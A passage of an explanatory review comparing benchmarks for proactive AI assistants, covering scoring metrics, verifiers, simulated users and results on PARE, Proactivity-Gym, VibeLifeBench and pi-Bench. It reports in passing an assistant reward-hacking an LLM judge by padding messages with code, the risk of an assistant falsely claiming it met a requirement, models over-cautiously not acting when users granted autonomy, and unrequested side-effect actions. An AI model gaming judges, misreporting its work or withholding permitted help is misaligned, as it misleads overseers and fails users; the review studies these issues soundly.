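The paper defines the proposal rate only in words, as the share of turns in which the assistant proposes a task:

$$R_{Propose} = \frac{\text{turns with a proposal}}{\text{all turns}}$$

Suppose Maria wants her calendar to show her dentist appointment at 16:00, and wants Tom to receive a message suggesting a call at 17:30.

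| Turn | Maria | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees a notification from the practice and opens the messaging app | Proposes to move the appointment to 16:00 |
| 2 | Ignores the proposal and reads the practice's message | Waits |
| 3 | Accepts | Moves the appointment |
| 4 | Goes back to her list of conversations | Proposes a reminder to buy toothpaste |
| 5 | Rejects | Keeps observing |
| 6 | Opens Tom's message | Proposes to suggest 17:30 to Tom |
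| 7 | Accepts | Sends the suggestion to a different Tom |
| 8–10 | Reads other messages | Keeps observing |

The assistant made three proposals in ten turns, a proposal rate of 30%. Maria accepted two of them, an acceptance rate of 67%, and one of her two goals was fulfilled, a goal success rate of 50%. The offer about Tom counts as accepted even though the message went to the wrong person, because acceptance depends only on what Maria believed when she answered.

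The benchmark's scoring is stricter than the goal-success formula. Its results count each run as a success or a failure, and according to the paper's appendix, a run earns a reward of 1 only if the user's goals are fulfilled. Maria's episode would therefore score 0, not 50%.

Users often ignore an offer until they have read more, so Nathani and colleagues analyse this behaviour separately. For six of the seven assistants they tested, the published figures are consistent with an acceptance rate that includes delayed acceptances and counts unanswered proposals as not accepted. A good offer near the end of an episode can therefore lower the rate because the user runs out of turns to accept it.

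Nathani and colleagues also suggest using these measures to train assistants, with a reward of +1 for an accepted proposal, −1 for a rejected one and 0 otherwise. This reward can favour an assistant with a lower acceptance rate. Ten accepted and five rejected proposals would score 5, while four accepted and none rejected would score 4. A proposal that the user ignores would carry no penalty.

A high acceptance rate is also weak evidence that help is useful. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn that a high rate can come from choosing easy users or from persuasive defaults.

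### Success@k and Success^k

Language models behave differently from one run to the next, so Nathani and colleagues ran every scenario four times. Besides the average, they report Success@k, the share of scenarios in which at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and Success^k, the share in which all $k$ succeed. If $x_{ji}$ is 1 when run $i$ of scenario $j$ succeeds, and there are $M$ scenarios, then

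$$\text{Success@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_i x_{ji} \qquad\quad \text{Success\^{}}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \prod_{i=1}^{k} x_{ji}$$

Two assistants with the same average success rate can have very different Success@4 and Success^4 scores. An assistant that succeeds in all four runs of half the scenarios and in no runs of the other half scores 50% on both. An assistant that succeeds in exactly two of the four runs of every scenario also averages 50%, but its Success@4 is 100% and its Success^4 is 0%.

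Success^k is more relevant to an assistant that can send email, because Maria cannot pick the best of four attempts after a wrong message has gone out. Some of the variation between attempts comes from the simulated user, which is also a language model, so a low value doesn't prove that the assistant is erratic. The gap between the two figures also widens as $k$ grows, so they are comparable between tests only at the same $k$.

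### How a scenario gets its success conditions

The benchmark has 143 scenarios, drafted by a coding agent that Nathani and colleagues built with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The agent can read PARE's code. It receives a list of apps to include, then works in four stages.

1. It writes a short story, which a language model compares with earlier ones to avoid duplicates.
2. It writes code that fills the apps with starting data.
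3. It writes the schedule of outside events, along with a reference solution consisting of the actions expected from the user and the assistant.
4. It writes the conditions for success.

After each of the last three stages, the program runs the scenario with only the scheduled events and the reference actions. If the run fails, the agent reads the error and tries again. The researchers then check that the finished scenario has a coherent story, correct conditions and realistic content.

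The reference run shows that the scenario works and that at least one solution passes, but not that bad solutions fail. A condition that checked only whether Maria's calendar contains an event called "Dentist" would pass both the reference run and an assistant that left the appointment at 15:00. The same agent writes the solution and the conditions, so both can contain the same misunderstanding. The human review is the main protection against this, but the paper doesn't report how many drafts the reviewers rejected.

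The paper is also unclear about whether the conditions check the final state or the actions taken. Its definition of success refers to the final state, but its account of the fourth stage refers to "the required actions for scenario completion". Checking for an action can give a different result from checking the data. In an example from Meta's *Scenarios API*, part of the documentation for the platform PARE is built on, the assistant must schedule a meeting, and the check searches the episode's events for a matching event. If the assistant scheduled the meeting and then deleted it, the original action would still be in the log, but the meeting would not be in the calendar.

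Conditions can also omit part of the task. The paper on *ARE* includes sample code for a scenario where the assistant must create a meeting and send an email with the subject "intro meeting". The code checks the meeting's start time and attendee and the email's recipient, but not the email's subject. The sample is only an illustration for developers, but a reviewer could easily miss the same gap in a real scenario.

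### How ARE's verifier compares actions

ARE's own verifier compares the assistant's actions with a reference solution, the shortest series of write actions that completes the task. A write action changes stored data, for example by sending an email. The verifier ignores read actions such as searches, because an assistant can gather the same information in many ways.

The verifier first counts how often the assistant used each tool that changes stored data. If the reference has one calendar edit and one message, the assistant must have made exactly one of each. The verifier then goes through the reference actions in order of dependency and looks for a match for each among the assistant's actions.

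- The details must agree. Some, such as the identifier of the email being answered, must be identical. For free text, a language model judges whether the two versions are equivalent.
- The order must respect dependencies. If two actions both depend on a third, the assistant may do them in either order, but only after the third.
- Where the scenario sets a delay, the timing must fit. In Meta's timed scenarios an action can be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

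The assistant passes if every reference action has a match. In scenarios with several rounds, the verifier checks each round separately. *Gaia2* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark that Meta built with ARE, calls this approach "goal-oriented" because the assistant can explore freely and complete independent goals in any order.

Meta's researchers tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled runs, and it agreed with the labels on 98% of them. Its precision was 0.99, so almost every run it passed deserved to pass. Its recall was 0.95, so it failed about one in twenty of the runs it should have passed. A language model that received all the actions and criteria at once agreed with the labels on only 72% of runs, and nearly half the runs it passed should have failed. This is good evidence for comparing actions one at a time instead of asking a model for an overall verdict. But the labels were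 the verdicts the verifier was expected to give, so the figures may be of little use in judging whether its rules are fair.

The verifier also had a weakness because it used a language model to judge free text. When the researchers used an early version of the verifier to reward an assistant during training, the assistant learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. The language model accepted these messages even though they contained no useful answer. The researchers fixed this by adding a check on the general style of messages.

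### Unforeseen solutions and side effects

Checking the final data can lead to different scoring mistakes than comparing actions. Suppose the reference solution for Maria's appointment is a single edit that changes the start time to 16:00.

| What the assistant does | Check that the stored dentist appointment is at 16:00 | Comparison with the reference actions |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the start time | Pass | Pass |
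| Deletes the appointment and creates a new one at 16:00 | Pass, unless the check looks for the old record's identifier | Fail |
| Moves it to 17:00 by mistake, then corrects it | Pass | Fail |
| Edits the time and also emails Maria's manager about it | Pass | Fail |

It is unfair to fail the second assistant, because Maria gets what she wanted. Meta's researchers acknowledge that the verifier assumes that no two write actions are equivalent, so an assistant that sends a message through the Messages app fails if the reference uses the Chats app. The researchers defend the comparison by pointing to cases like the third, where the final data don't show a mistake that could matter for safety.

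The assumption is reasonable in Meta's scenarios because people wrote the instructions so that only one set of write actions would fulfil them. A proactive assistant receives no such instruction. It could tell Tom about 17:30 in a message or an email, or send him a calendar invitation, and Maria might be happy with any of these. The more good solutions there are, the more often a strict comparison will reject one. Even a check on the final data covers only the goals the scenario's author thought of. If the assistant spots another real need and Maria welcomes its offer to help, the goal success rate doesn't change.

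The last row shows the more serious problem for a check on the final data. Maria's appointment is correct, but her manager now knows about it. One remedy is to compare the whole database before and after the episode, accept any route to the intended change, and flag changes to unrelated records. This would catch the extra email without penalising an assistant that replaced the appointment instead of editing it. Someone would still have to decide which other changes are harmless.

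An assistant can cause harm without changing any data. For example, it can read years of private messages before making one sensible offer, without failing either kind of check. PARE reports the number of read actions, but as a sign of how thoroughly an assistant gathers information. The PARE paper doesn't report the exposure of sensitive data, unauthorised actions, the severity of harm or whether the assistant undid its mistakes, all of which the survey by Tang and colleagues recommends reporting.

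### Would the user have managed alone?

PARE's goal success rate counts work by either the user or the assistant, so it measures only whether the two reached the goal. To measure how much the assistant helped, a researcher must also know how often the user would have succeeded without it.

Tang and colleagues define the value of an assistant $\pi$ relative to a baseline $\pi_0$, such as permanent silence, as

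$$\Delta V(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}[Y^{\pi} - Y^{\pi_0}] - \lambda^{\top}\, \mathbb{E}[C^{\pi} - C^{\pi_0}]$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $C$ lists costs such as burden, lost privacy and risk, and $\lambda$ gives each cost a weight. Suppose users reach 40% of their goals with an assistant and 30% without one. The assistant adds 10 percentage points, not 40. If it makes three offers per episode and each costs the user the equivalent of 2 points, its net value is 4 points.

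Nathani and colleagues report no runs without an assistant. Only 3.0% of runs with their weakest assistant succeeded, even though the simulated user could work on the task throughout, which suggests that she would rarely succeed alone. But this assistant may have held her back, since most of its offers sent her looking for more information. Her own work also would not have counted in any scenario that checks for actions by the assistant.

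An assistant can also make the result worse. In PARE, each answer to an offer uses up one of the user's ten turns, leaving her fewer for her task. Tang and colleagues cite research in which a model predicted failures well but its interventions lowered overall success, because intervening can spoil an attempt that would have succeeded.

Nobody can observe a real person's afternoon both with and without help. The comparison is much easier in a simulation, where the researcher can restore the starting data, remove the assistant and run the scenario again. The simulated user varies between runs, so each scenario is repeated several times. Four runs of all 143 scenarios would take 572 episodes, as many as Nathani and colleagues ran for each assistant in their main experiment.

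An assistant that completes more tasks does not always help more, even when compared with a baseline. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), Teo, Jain and Gerstenberg had language models watch a simulated student work on programming, mathematics and brain teasers. The models stepped in earlier and more often than human teachers, and tended to give complete solutions where the teachers gave hints. A check on the finished exercise would favour the complete solution, although the student may learn less from it.

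### What an interruption costs

The drawbacks in that comparison include demands on the user's attention, which are hard to measure. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), treated them as a factor in deciding whether to act. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had opened, estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked her, or went ahead.

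He assigned a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts and whether the user wanted it to. Let $b$ be how much better acting is than silence when the user wants help, and $c$ how much worse it is when she doesn't. If $p$ is the probability that she wants help, acting is better on average when $pb > (1-p)c$. The program should therefore act only if $p$ exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{c}{b + c}$$

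If a wanted action gains 3 points and an unwanted one loses 1, the threshold for acting is 25%. If the user is concentrating on something else and the loss rises to 3, the threshold rises to 50%. If she is in a hurry, failing to give needed help may do more harm, which lowers the threshold. Asking first usually does less harm than an unwanted action but less good than a wanted one, so it is best at intermediate probabilities. *PRISM*, a 2026 design for proactive agents, similarly bases its threshold on the relative harm of missed help and false alarms.

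Horvitz also studied when to offer help. People took longer to be ready for scheduling help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. *Multitasking with Alexa* (2019) notes that interruptions tend to be less disruptive at natural breaks within a task. Research described in *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) found that some people don't mind interruptions at work, while others find them a serious disturbance.

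PARE's proposal rate includes none of this. An offer during a pause counts the same as one in the middle of a difficult email, and a welcome offer counts the same as a useless one. Nathani and colleagues mark a lower rate as better because too many proposals can annoy the user, but an assistant that never spoke would have a perfect rate of 0%. They therefore read the rate together with acceptance, and the two can be multiplied to estimate how often the assistant makes an offer that the user doesn't accept:

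$$R_{Propose} \times (1 - R_{Accept})$$

If an assistant makes offers in 20% of turns and the user accepts 90% of them, it makes an unaccepted offer in 2% of turns. If another makes offers in 10% of turns and the user accepts 40% of them, it makes an unaccepted offer in 6% of turns. The second assistant looks better because its proposal rate is lower, but it needlessly interrupts the user three times as often.

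Even this product is hard to apply to daily life, because a turn in PARE has no fixed length and the scenarios are built around something the assistant could usefully do. On a real phone, hours may pass without such an opportunity. Tang and colleagues recommend counting false interventions per hour over a complete record, including the quiet periods, and measuring how long the user takes to return to her original task.

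Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested directly whether counting is enough. They studied agents that ask customers questions while handling service requests or shopping. Their measure charges one unit for each question $q$ and adds two surcharges:

$$A = \sum_{q} \left[\,1 + e(q) + w(q)\,\right]$$

The first, $e(q)$, rises from 0 to 1 as the question becomes harder to read. The second, $w(q)$, also rises from 0 to 1 as the question becomes less worth asking, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. A language model rates both. A clear and necessary question might receive a penalty of 1.2 units, while a confusing and avoidable one might receive 2.4.

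When people compared two conversations with the same number of questions, their judgment of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time, excluding ties. Counting questions therefore misses differences in effort that people notice. Even so, limiting agents to between one and three questions cut the measured effort by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of their task score with unlimited questions.

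These customers had already started a conversation and were expecting questions, whereas a proactive assistant interrupts someone who is doing something else. The formula has no term for how absorbed that person is, a factor central to Horvitz's account. A researcher could add one, but would then need evidence of how disruptive an interruption is at different moments.

In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a 2026 survey of intervention timing, Tao An finds that this evidence is missing. Research from 1999 to 2017 carefully modelled the burden of interruptions, but the systems of the time could do little for the user. Recent studies use capable assistants but measure only parts of that burden, such as false alarms or mental effort. Mobile health researchers can randomise when an app intervenes and compare a validated short-term outcome. General assistants have no agreed outcome of this kind,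 so An proposes a benchmark with an explicit penalty for interrupting.

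## What have executable tests found?

The best assistants reached the user's goal in about 42% of runs on PARE-Bench, the set of 143 scenarios built for PARE. Nathani and colleagues tested seven language models, running each scenario four times with a limit of ten turns and using GPT-5-mini to simulate the user. Four of the models were large commercial ones, and the other three were open models with three or four billion parameters, small enough that they might run on a phone.

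| Assistant | Runs that succeeded | Offers accepted | Turns with an offer | Scenarios solved at least once in four runs | Scenarios solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 67.1% | 19.1% | 64.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 78.2% | 12.8% | 60.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 70.2% | 28.1% | 57.3% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 71.2% | 16.5% | 59.4% | 11.9% |
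| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 63.7% | 20.5% | 35.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 58.4% | 23.0% | 23.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 7.7% | 0.7% |

The large models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published PARE-Bench scores for their successors. The 42% is therefore a poor guide to how a current assistant would score. The comparisons between assistants and between the columns are more likely to remain accurate.

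The more successful assistants also looked up more information before acting. The large models made about 20 read actions per scenario, Qwen and Llama about 17, and Gemma about 9. Nathani and colleagues conclude that an assistant needs to gather enough information before it can infer a goal correctly. That is plausible, but the seven models differ widely in ability, so it is hard to tell whether reading more helps or whether stronger models both read more and succeed more often.

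### Accepted offers and finished work

In the PARE results, users accepted 63.7% of Qwen's offers and 67.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's, but Gemini reached the user's goal in 42.1% of runs and Qwen in only 18.5%. A test that recorded only whether users accepted would rate the two models almost equally. This is the best evidence in the PARE results for also checking the stored data to see whether the help achieved the user's goal.

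A test of offers alone would still have ranked most of the assistants correctly, since 17 of the 21 possible pairs are in the same order on acceptance as on success. The main exception is Gemini 3 Flash, which is fourth on acceptance and narrowly first on success. The acceptance rates also do not show how far Qwen and Llama are behind the large models.

Nathani and colleagues infer that small models struggle more with carrying out tasks than with working out what the user wants. The two columns don't quite show this, because one counts offers and the other counts runs. For example, Qwen might offer to set a reminder and do so correctly after the user accepts, when the scenario's goal was to answer a colleague's email. The acceptance rate would rise, but the run would fail. A better test would have a stronger model carry out the offers that users accepted from Qwen. If success rose to Gemini's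 level, execution was the problem. Nathani and colleagues suggest such a pairing as future work.

A similar gap exists among agents that work on request. *GAUGE* (2026) compares a language model judge's ratings of an agent's work on retail tasks with a check on whether the task was done. Of the runs that the judge rated at least 5 out of 7, 43.6% had failed the check when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, and 66.7% when GPT-5.4 did. These rates come from twelve variants of one agent in an experiment on degraded performance, so failure was common, and a good agent would produce fewer highly rated failures.

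### Early offers and the ten-turn limit

Nathani and colleagues count an offer as premature if the user ignores it and looks for more information. This happened to 74.7% of Gemma's offers, compared with 15–23% for the large models and 27–29% for Qwen and Llama.

Gemma also had the lowest share of offers rejected outright, at 6.4%, so counting only rejections would have made it look like the least annoying of the seven assistants.

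Many of Gemma's offers seem to have been wrong as well as premature. If they had only been early, users should have accepted most of them after reading further. But when users eventually answered offers they had first ignored, they accepted only about half of Gemma's, compared with nearly nine in ten of Claude's and GPT-5's.

Depending on the assistant, 62–80% of ignored offers were still unanswered when the ten turns ran out. The published figures imply that about 14% of all Claude's offers were unresolved at the end, including those made too late for any response, while users rejected about 9%. The turn limit therefore accounts for more of Claude's unaccepted offers than user rejections do.

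A higher turn limit might also raise the success rates, since the assistant cannot change anything until the user accepts its offer. But a user who ignored an offer on turn three and had not returned to it by turn ten may never have intended to. Nathani and colleagues suggest studying higher limits but report no such runs, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Multiplying the share of turns in which an assistant made an offer by the share of its offers that were not accepted gives the share of turns with an unaccepted offer. This was 2.8% for Claude, 4.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.4% for GPT-5 and 11.7% for Gemma. Gemma had the highest share even though it made offers less often than any assistant except Claude (the paper's text wrongly gives Gemma the lowest offer rate).

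### Are weaker assistants less consistent?

Claude succeeded at least once in 60.8% of scenarios but in all four runs of only 18.2%. One might take this to mean that its success is largely a matter of luck. But if it had had the same 42% chance in every scenario, the two figures would have been about 89% and 3%:

$$1 - (1 - 0.42)^4 \approx 0.89 \qquad\qquad 0.42^4 \approx 0.03$$

The real figures are much closer together, so the scenarios must differ greatly in difficulty. Claude solved 26 scenarios every time, failed 56 every time, and had mixed results on the other 61, where it succeeded in a little over half of its runs. Some of the 56 may be too hard for Claude, while others may have faulty success conditions or need more than ten turns. Someone would have to read through them to tell which.

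Nathani and colleagues draw a different conclusion from these columns, that smaller models are "far less consistent", because Claude's figure for at least one success is 3.3 times its figure for four successes, while Llama's is 17 times. But this ratio rises steeply as the success rate falls, however consistent the assistant is. If an assistant had an equal chance of success in every scenario, the ratio would be about 28 at a 42% success rate and about 3,400 at a 10% success rate.

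Llama's ratio also depends on just two scenarios, the only ones it solved four times. Solving one more scenario four times would have lowered the ratio from 17 to about 11, which is roughly the ratio for Gemma, a much weaker assistant.

Consistency can also be measured by how often an assistant succeeded on the scenarios it solved at least once. Claude succeeded in 69% of those runs and Llama in 42%. Claude seems more dependable, though this measure also tends to fall with the overall success rate, and the difference is much smaller than a comparison of 3.3 with 17 suggests.

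### Failing tools and spam

Nathani and colleagues repeated the experiment with tools that failed at random 10%, 20% or 40% of the time. The assistants made about as many offers as before, and users accepted about as many of them. Claude's success rate stayed between 40% and 45% even at the highest failure rate, and Qwen's stayed between 18% and 20%. The researchers report that Llama's dropped from 20% to 8%, but Llama scored only 10.0% in the main results, and they don't explain the higher starting point. Measured from 10%, the drop would be two percentage points.

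An assistant that reads the error and tries again should lose little performance to failed commands, which makes Claude's stability less remarkable. PARE gives the assistant up to ten steps to carry out an accepted offer, and if failures are independent, a command that fails 40% of the time will work within three attempts 94% of the time.

Another experiment added irrelevant notifications, such as promotional emails, at random moments, averaging two, four or six a minute. Claude and Qwen maintained their success rates, while those of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama fell. Offer and acceptance rates again stayed steady, which is a little odd, since one would expect a distracted assistant to make worse offers. Perhaps the assistants made different offers that were just as acceptable but less relevant to the goal. Or perhaps the notifications distracted the simulated user, who also receives them,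 so the assistant was not solely responsible for the lower success rates.

### A week with the same assistant

An episode in PARE ends after ten turns, so an assistant never has to deal with the consequences of its actions from a previous day. Each of the ten scenarios in Proactivity-Gym, which Oh and colleagues published in September 2026, lasts a week or more. Stored records persist throughout, and later tasks depend on earlier actions.

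In one scenario, a user called Jordan asks on Monday whether a computer monitor really costs £150. A good assistant answers, notices that Jordan's laptop also needs a £10 cable, and arranges to check the stock on Tuesday morning. The Tuesday task exists only if the assistant arranged it. If the assistant then orders the monitor, the delivery arrives on Friday with the wrong cable, and the assistant should prepare a request for a replacement. On Sunday the price drops to £135. If Jordan has bought the monitor, the assistant should prepare a claim for the £15 difference; if not, it should point out the new price.

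The right action on Sunday therefore depends on what the assistant did on Tuesday, so no fixed record could fit every assistant. The longer design can also test whether an assistant returns to work it has postponed and remembers what the user has allowed.

There are three versions of Jordan. One wants to approve every change, one lets the assistant save a purchase plan but not buy anything, and one lets it make the £160 purchase on its own. Fixed rules determine whether Jordan approves a request. A language model only writes the reply, so careless wording cannot turn a refusal into permission.

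Oh and colleagues tested nine models, each in up to three harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and permissions. They ran each of the 23 combinations of model and harness 90 times. The table shows a selection.

| Model and harness | Task capability (out of 100) | Timing of work | Match with the autonomy the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% |
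| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenClaw | 56.7 | 19.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 10.0% | 51.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 44.6 | 7.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Codex | 14.4 | 0.6% | 44.0% |

Claude Opus 5 averaged 65.1 for capability, 51.7% for timing and 52.4% for autonomy across its two harnesses. No other model averaged as much as 20% for timing. But Claude Opus 5's timing score was 21 percentage points higher in one harness than in the other, a difference that a single average hides. An assistant's ability to keep track of postponed work may depend as much on the surrounding software as on the model.

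The timing score measures how the assistant prioritizes two competing tasks, not whether it interrupts at a bad moment. Each scenario contains one such conflict. In one, Jordan has a 20-minute phone session on Tuesday, which is too short for both a ten-minute purchase review and a 20-minute warranty discussion. Orders close at noon, but the warranty can wait up to 30 days. The assistant gets credit only if it deals with the purchase now and explicitly postpones the warranty discussion. If it deals with the purchase but never mentions the warranty, it scores zero.

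This strictness explains many of the low scores. Across all combinations, assistants picked the urgent task in 44% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 11%. Claude Opus 5 with OpenClaw picked the urgent task in 84% of runs and explicitly postponed the other in 65%. Forgetting the warranty is a failure, but a less serious one than choosing the wrong task. The two language models that judged the runs also disagreed about how often the assistant chose the urgent task, with one putting it at 31% of runs and the other at 57%. They agreed more on whether a run deserved full credit, mostly because few runs did.

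The autonomy score needs a baseline, because even Qwen 3.5 2B, which could barely do the tasks, matched the user's wishes 44.0% of the time in Codex, about eight points below the average for Claude Opus 5. Presumably a model that does little will often be right by accident when the user wants to keep control. The common mistake was too much caution. When the user wanted the assistant to go ahead without asking, models made no valid attempt to act in 77% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%.

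The capability scores show a gap similar to the one between Qwen's offers and its results in PARE. The judges gave Claude Opus 5's work about 75 out of 100 for being correct and based on what the model had observed, but 58 for being complete and ready to use. GPT-5.6 Sol's work scored 67 and 35.

All these results come from models with reasoning turned off. When Oh and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at its highest reasoning effort, its capability score rose from 50 to 59 and its timing score from 10% to 17%, but how closely it matched the wanted level of autonomy barely changed. People who use these models with reasoning on can expect somewhat better help than the table shows.

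### A month of unannounced changes

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and Evolvent AI, covers a longer period. Its 200 tasks, such as planning a family trip or following a dispute with a landlord, last a median of 29 simulated days. The assistant works with up to twelve of 22 simulated services, including email, banking and flight booking. Code applies every change to the services' data, which persist for the whole task.

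This benchmark adds changes to stored data that the assistant is not notified about, which make up 1,483 of its 7,453 scheduled events. For example, an airline may mark a flight as delayed. The assistant gets no turn when this happens, so it can find out only by checking the booking again when something else gives it a turn. In PARE, by contrast, the assistant receives a full notification of each new email.

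The score is the weighted share of checks that the assistant passes, and the median task has 58 checks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the seven models with 32.5 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 30.1, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest with 21.1. Claude's score means that it earned about a third of the available credit on an average task, not that it completed a third of the tasks.

One task is a 20-day trip to Japan with the user's parents. The mother's passport expires too soon to meet the scenario's entry rule. The assistant has the expiry date from the start, but the models failed to raise the problem before choosing flights. They also failed to select new seats after the airline changed the aircraft. The models did not refuse a fraudulent email request for a visa fee in any run, though this does not necessarily mean that they paid it.

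The low scores probably reflect the design of some checks as well as poor assistance. These checks require the assistant to leave a record in a particular form, linked to earlier stages of the task, and almost no run of any model passed them. The models did write notes, some of which might have satisfied a user, but the notes rarely met these requirements.

*VibeLifeBench* also names proactivity as one of the models' largest weaknesses, along with keeping records. This holds for the weaker models, but GPT-5.5 did better on proactivity than on any of the other four abilities listed, and Claude Opus 5 did better on it than on three of them. The differences are small, and checks were sorted into abilities by keywords in their names, so the order is weak evidence of the models' relative strengths.

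Models did worse as a task went on. Claude Opus 5 passed 52.0% of the stage-by-stage checks in the first third of a task and 37.7% in the last, and every other model also declined by 10 to 15 points. But longer tasks were not harder overall; the correlation between a task's score and its length in days was only 0.02. Scores likely fell within tasks because later checks depend on earlier work, so a flight booked wrongly in week one causes failures in week four, which a test of single moments would miss.

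The scripted user is a weaker part of *VibeLifeBench*'s design. Every message is written in advance, so the user can't react to an unexpected offer or give an unscripted answer. This matters because the assistant must ask before taking certain steps, such as changing a confirmed booking. The benchmark can test whether the assistant asks, but the assistant gets approval only if the script includes it.

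### Requests with something left unsaid

*π-Bench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a milder form of proactivity, in which the user usually begins with a request but leaves some requirements unstated, such as a file-naming convention settled in an earlier session. The benchmark follows five simulated professionals through 20 sessions each. Their files carry over between sessions, and some tasks use apps based on AppWorld, so state persists. The simulated user talks to the assistant and reads its work but doesn't operate the apps.

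Each assistant receives two scores. Proactivity is the share of unstated requirements that the assistant either meets unprompted or asks about specifically. Completeness is the share of checklist items that the final work satisfies. If the assistant neither meets a requirement nor asks about it, the user eventually mentions it, so a passive assistant can still complete the task.

Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 61.6% for completeness, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 60.0%, but only 43.1% for proactivity, against Gemini's 57.1%. Scoring only the finished work would therefore rank Kimi higher, even though its users had to notice more for themselves. PARE's success rate has the same limitation. Scoring only offers can also mislead, as Qwen's results in PARE show, so tests should measure both offers and outcomes.

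The researchers also removed the earlier sessions from tasks that depended on them. Across three models, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by 2.5. Without the history, the assistants were worse at guessing what the user would want, but they did the work almost as well once told. A benchmark made of separate samples would therefore not fully measure how much a user's history helps a proactive assistant.

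Even when an environment keeps persistent data, the scoring may not check them. For the proactivity score, a language model decides whether the assistant has met an unstated requirement, and its instructions are to trust the assistant's wording. An assistant that falsely reported having followed the naming rule could therefore get credit for it. The completeness score offers some protection, because scripts verify items such as whether an order contains the right product in the right quantity, but they cover only 168 of the 678 checklist items, and a language model judges the rest. Human experts disagreed with fewer than 3% of the verdicts on either score, which suggests that the judge applied its rules well but is weaker evidence that the rules would catch a false report.

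### Has anyone compared the two kinds of test directly?

No study appears to have run the same proactive assistants through text-based and executable versions of the same scenarios, which would directly test the argument of Nathani and colleagues. The existing scores, an F1 of 66% in Lu and colleagues' experiments and a success rate of 42% in PARE, can't replace that experiment because they come from different models working on different tasks.

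*OccuBench* (2026) comes closest to comparing text simulations with executable environments, though its agents do professional tasks on request. It uses language models to simulate the environments and checks whether the ranking of agents changes when a different model does the simulating. With a capable simulator, only four of the 28 pairs of agents changed order, all of them involving middling agents with similar scores. This is encouraging for text simulations, but two language models may agree because they make the same mistakes, and *OccuBench* didn't compare either simulator with an executable environment.

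As one would expect, a weaker simulator caused an agent to fail despite a sound strategy. In a task about passing on an urgent technical problem, the simulator, GPT-5.2, left the only suitable database specialist out of the staff list, although the description of the environment included him. The agent therefore assigned the one person it was shown.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* compares simulated responses with real ones. In one of its tests, a judge guesses which of two responses came from the real environment. This test measures how convincing a single response is, but not how often a text simulation would pass an assistant that should fail or fail one that should pass.

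A direct comparison could use PARE's scenarios. A language model would replace the code and receive the same starting data and scheduled events, while the assistants and the simulated user stayed the same. Researchers would then compare the verdicts from the text and executable runs. They would need to allow for chance, because Claude's results imply that two executable runs of the same scenario disagree in 21–27% of cases. If text and executable runs disagreed about as often, this would not be evidence against the text simulation.

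Replaying a finished PARE run would avoid most of this noise. Researchers could feed the user's and assistant's commands from that run to the language model one by one, then check whether its description of the final state leads to the same verdict as the database. Since the actions would be identical in both versions, any difference would come from how the text simulation tracked their effects.

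## How far can a simulated user stand in for a person?

PARE's database records exactly what the user and the assistant do, but a language model decides what the user does. If a simulated Maria accepts an offer that a real person would have ignored, the calendar will still correctly store the result. The main objection to executable tests is that the simulated user may not act as a real person would. This also applies to text-based gyms, where a language model plays the user too, so it is no reason to prefer them. It limits how much a success rate from either kind of test can reveal about people.

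### The instructions for PARE's simulated user

The simulated user is given a task and instructed to behave like a real person with a phone. When an offer arrives, it must check whether the offer fits what it was trying to do, matches its recent actions, and can be carried out with the available apps. It must also consider whether accepting would interrupt its real goal. It is told twice to be "EXTREMELY STRICT about accepting proposals", and it should reject vague offers and any offer it is unsure about.

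Some such correction is sensible, because language models tend to agree to things. When Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o as an untrained judge, it accepted almost everything. But Nathani and colleagues did not compare their simulated user with people, so nobody knows whether it is about as strict as a person or much stricter.

The rule against vague offers has some support. In Yang and colleagues' user study of ProAgent, participants preferred concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons, to generic questions about whether they needed help, which they often found an unnecessary interruption.

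Another rule works against proactive help by requiring the simulated user to be "absolutely sure" that an offer relates to its notifications and its own actions before accepting it. Suppose the assistant looks through Maria's calendar and finds that she has agreed to two trips on the same weekend. If no notification mentions the clash and she is busy with something else, the instructions favour rejecting the assistant's offer to help, although a real Maria would probably be grateful.

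Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may also lack fatigue, moods and the habit of doing several things at once.

### Three simulated users, four assistants

To test how much the choice of user model matters, Nathani and colleagues ran 50 of their scenarios with three models playing the user. They paired each user model with four assistants and ran each pair four times per scenario. The table gives the success rate, with the share of offers accepted in brackets.

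| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5% (79.8%) | 26.0% (49.5%) | 36.5% (80.0%) |
| GPT-5 | 37.0% (70.7%) | 25.0% (34.7%) | 36.5% (77.0%) |
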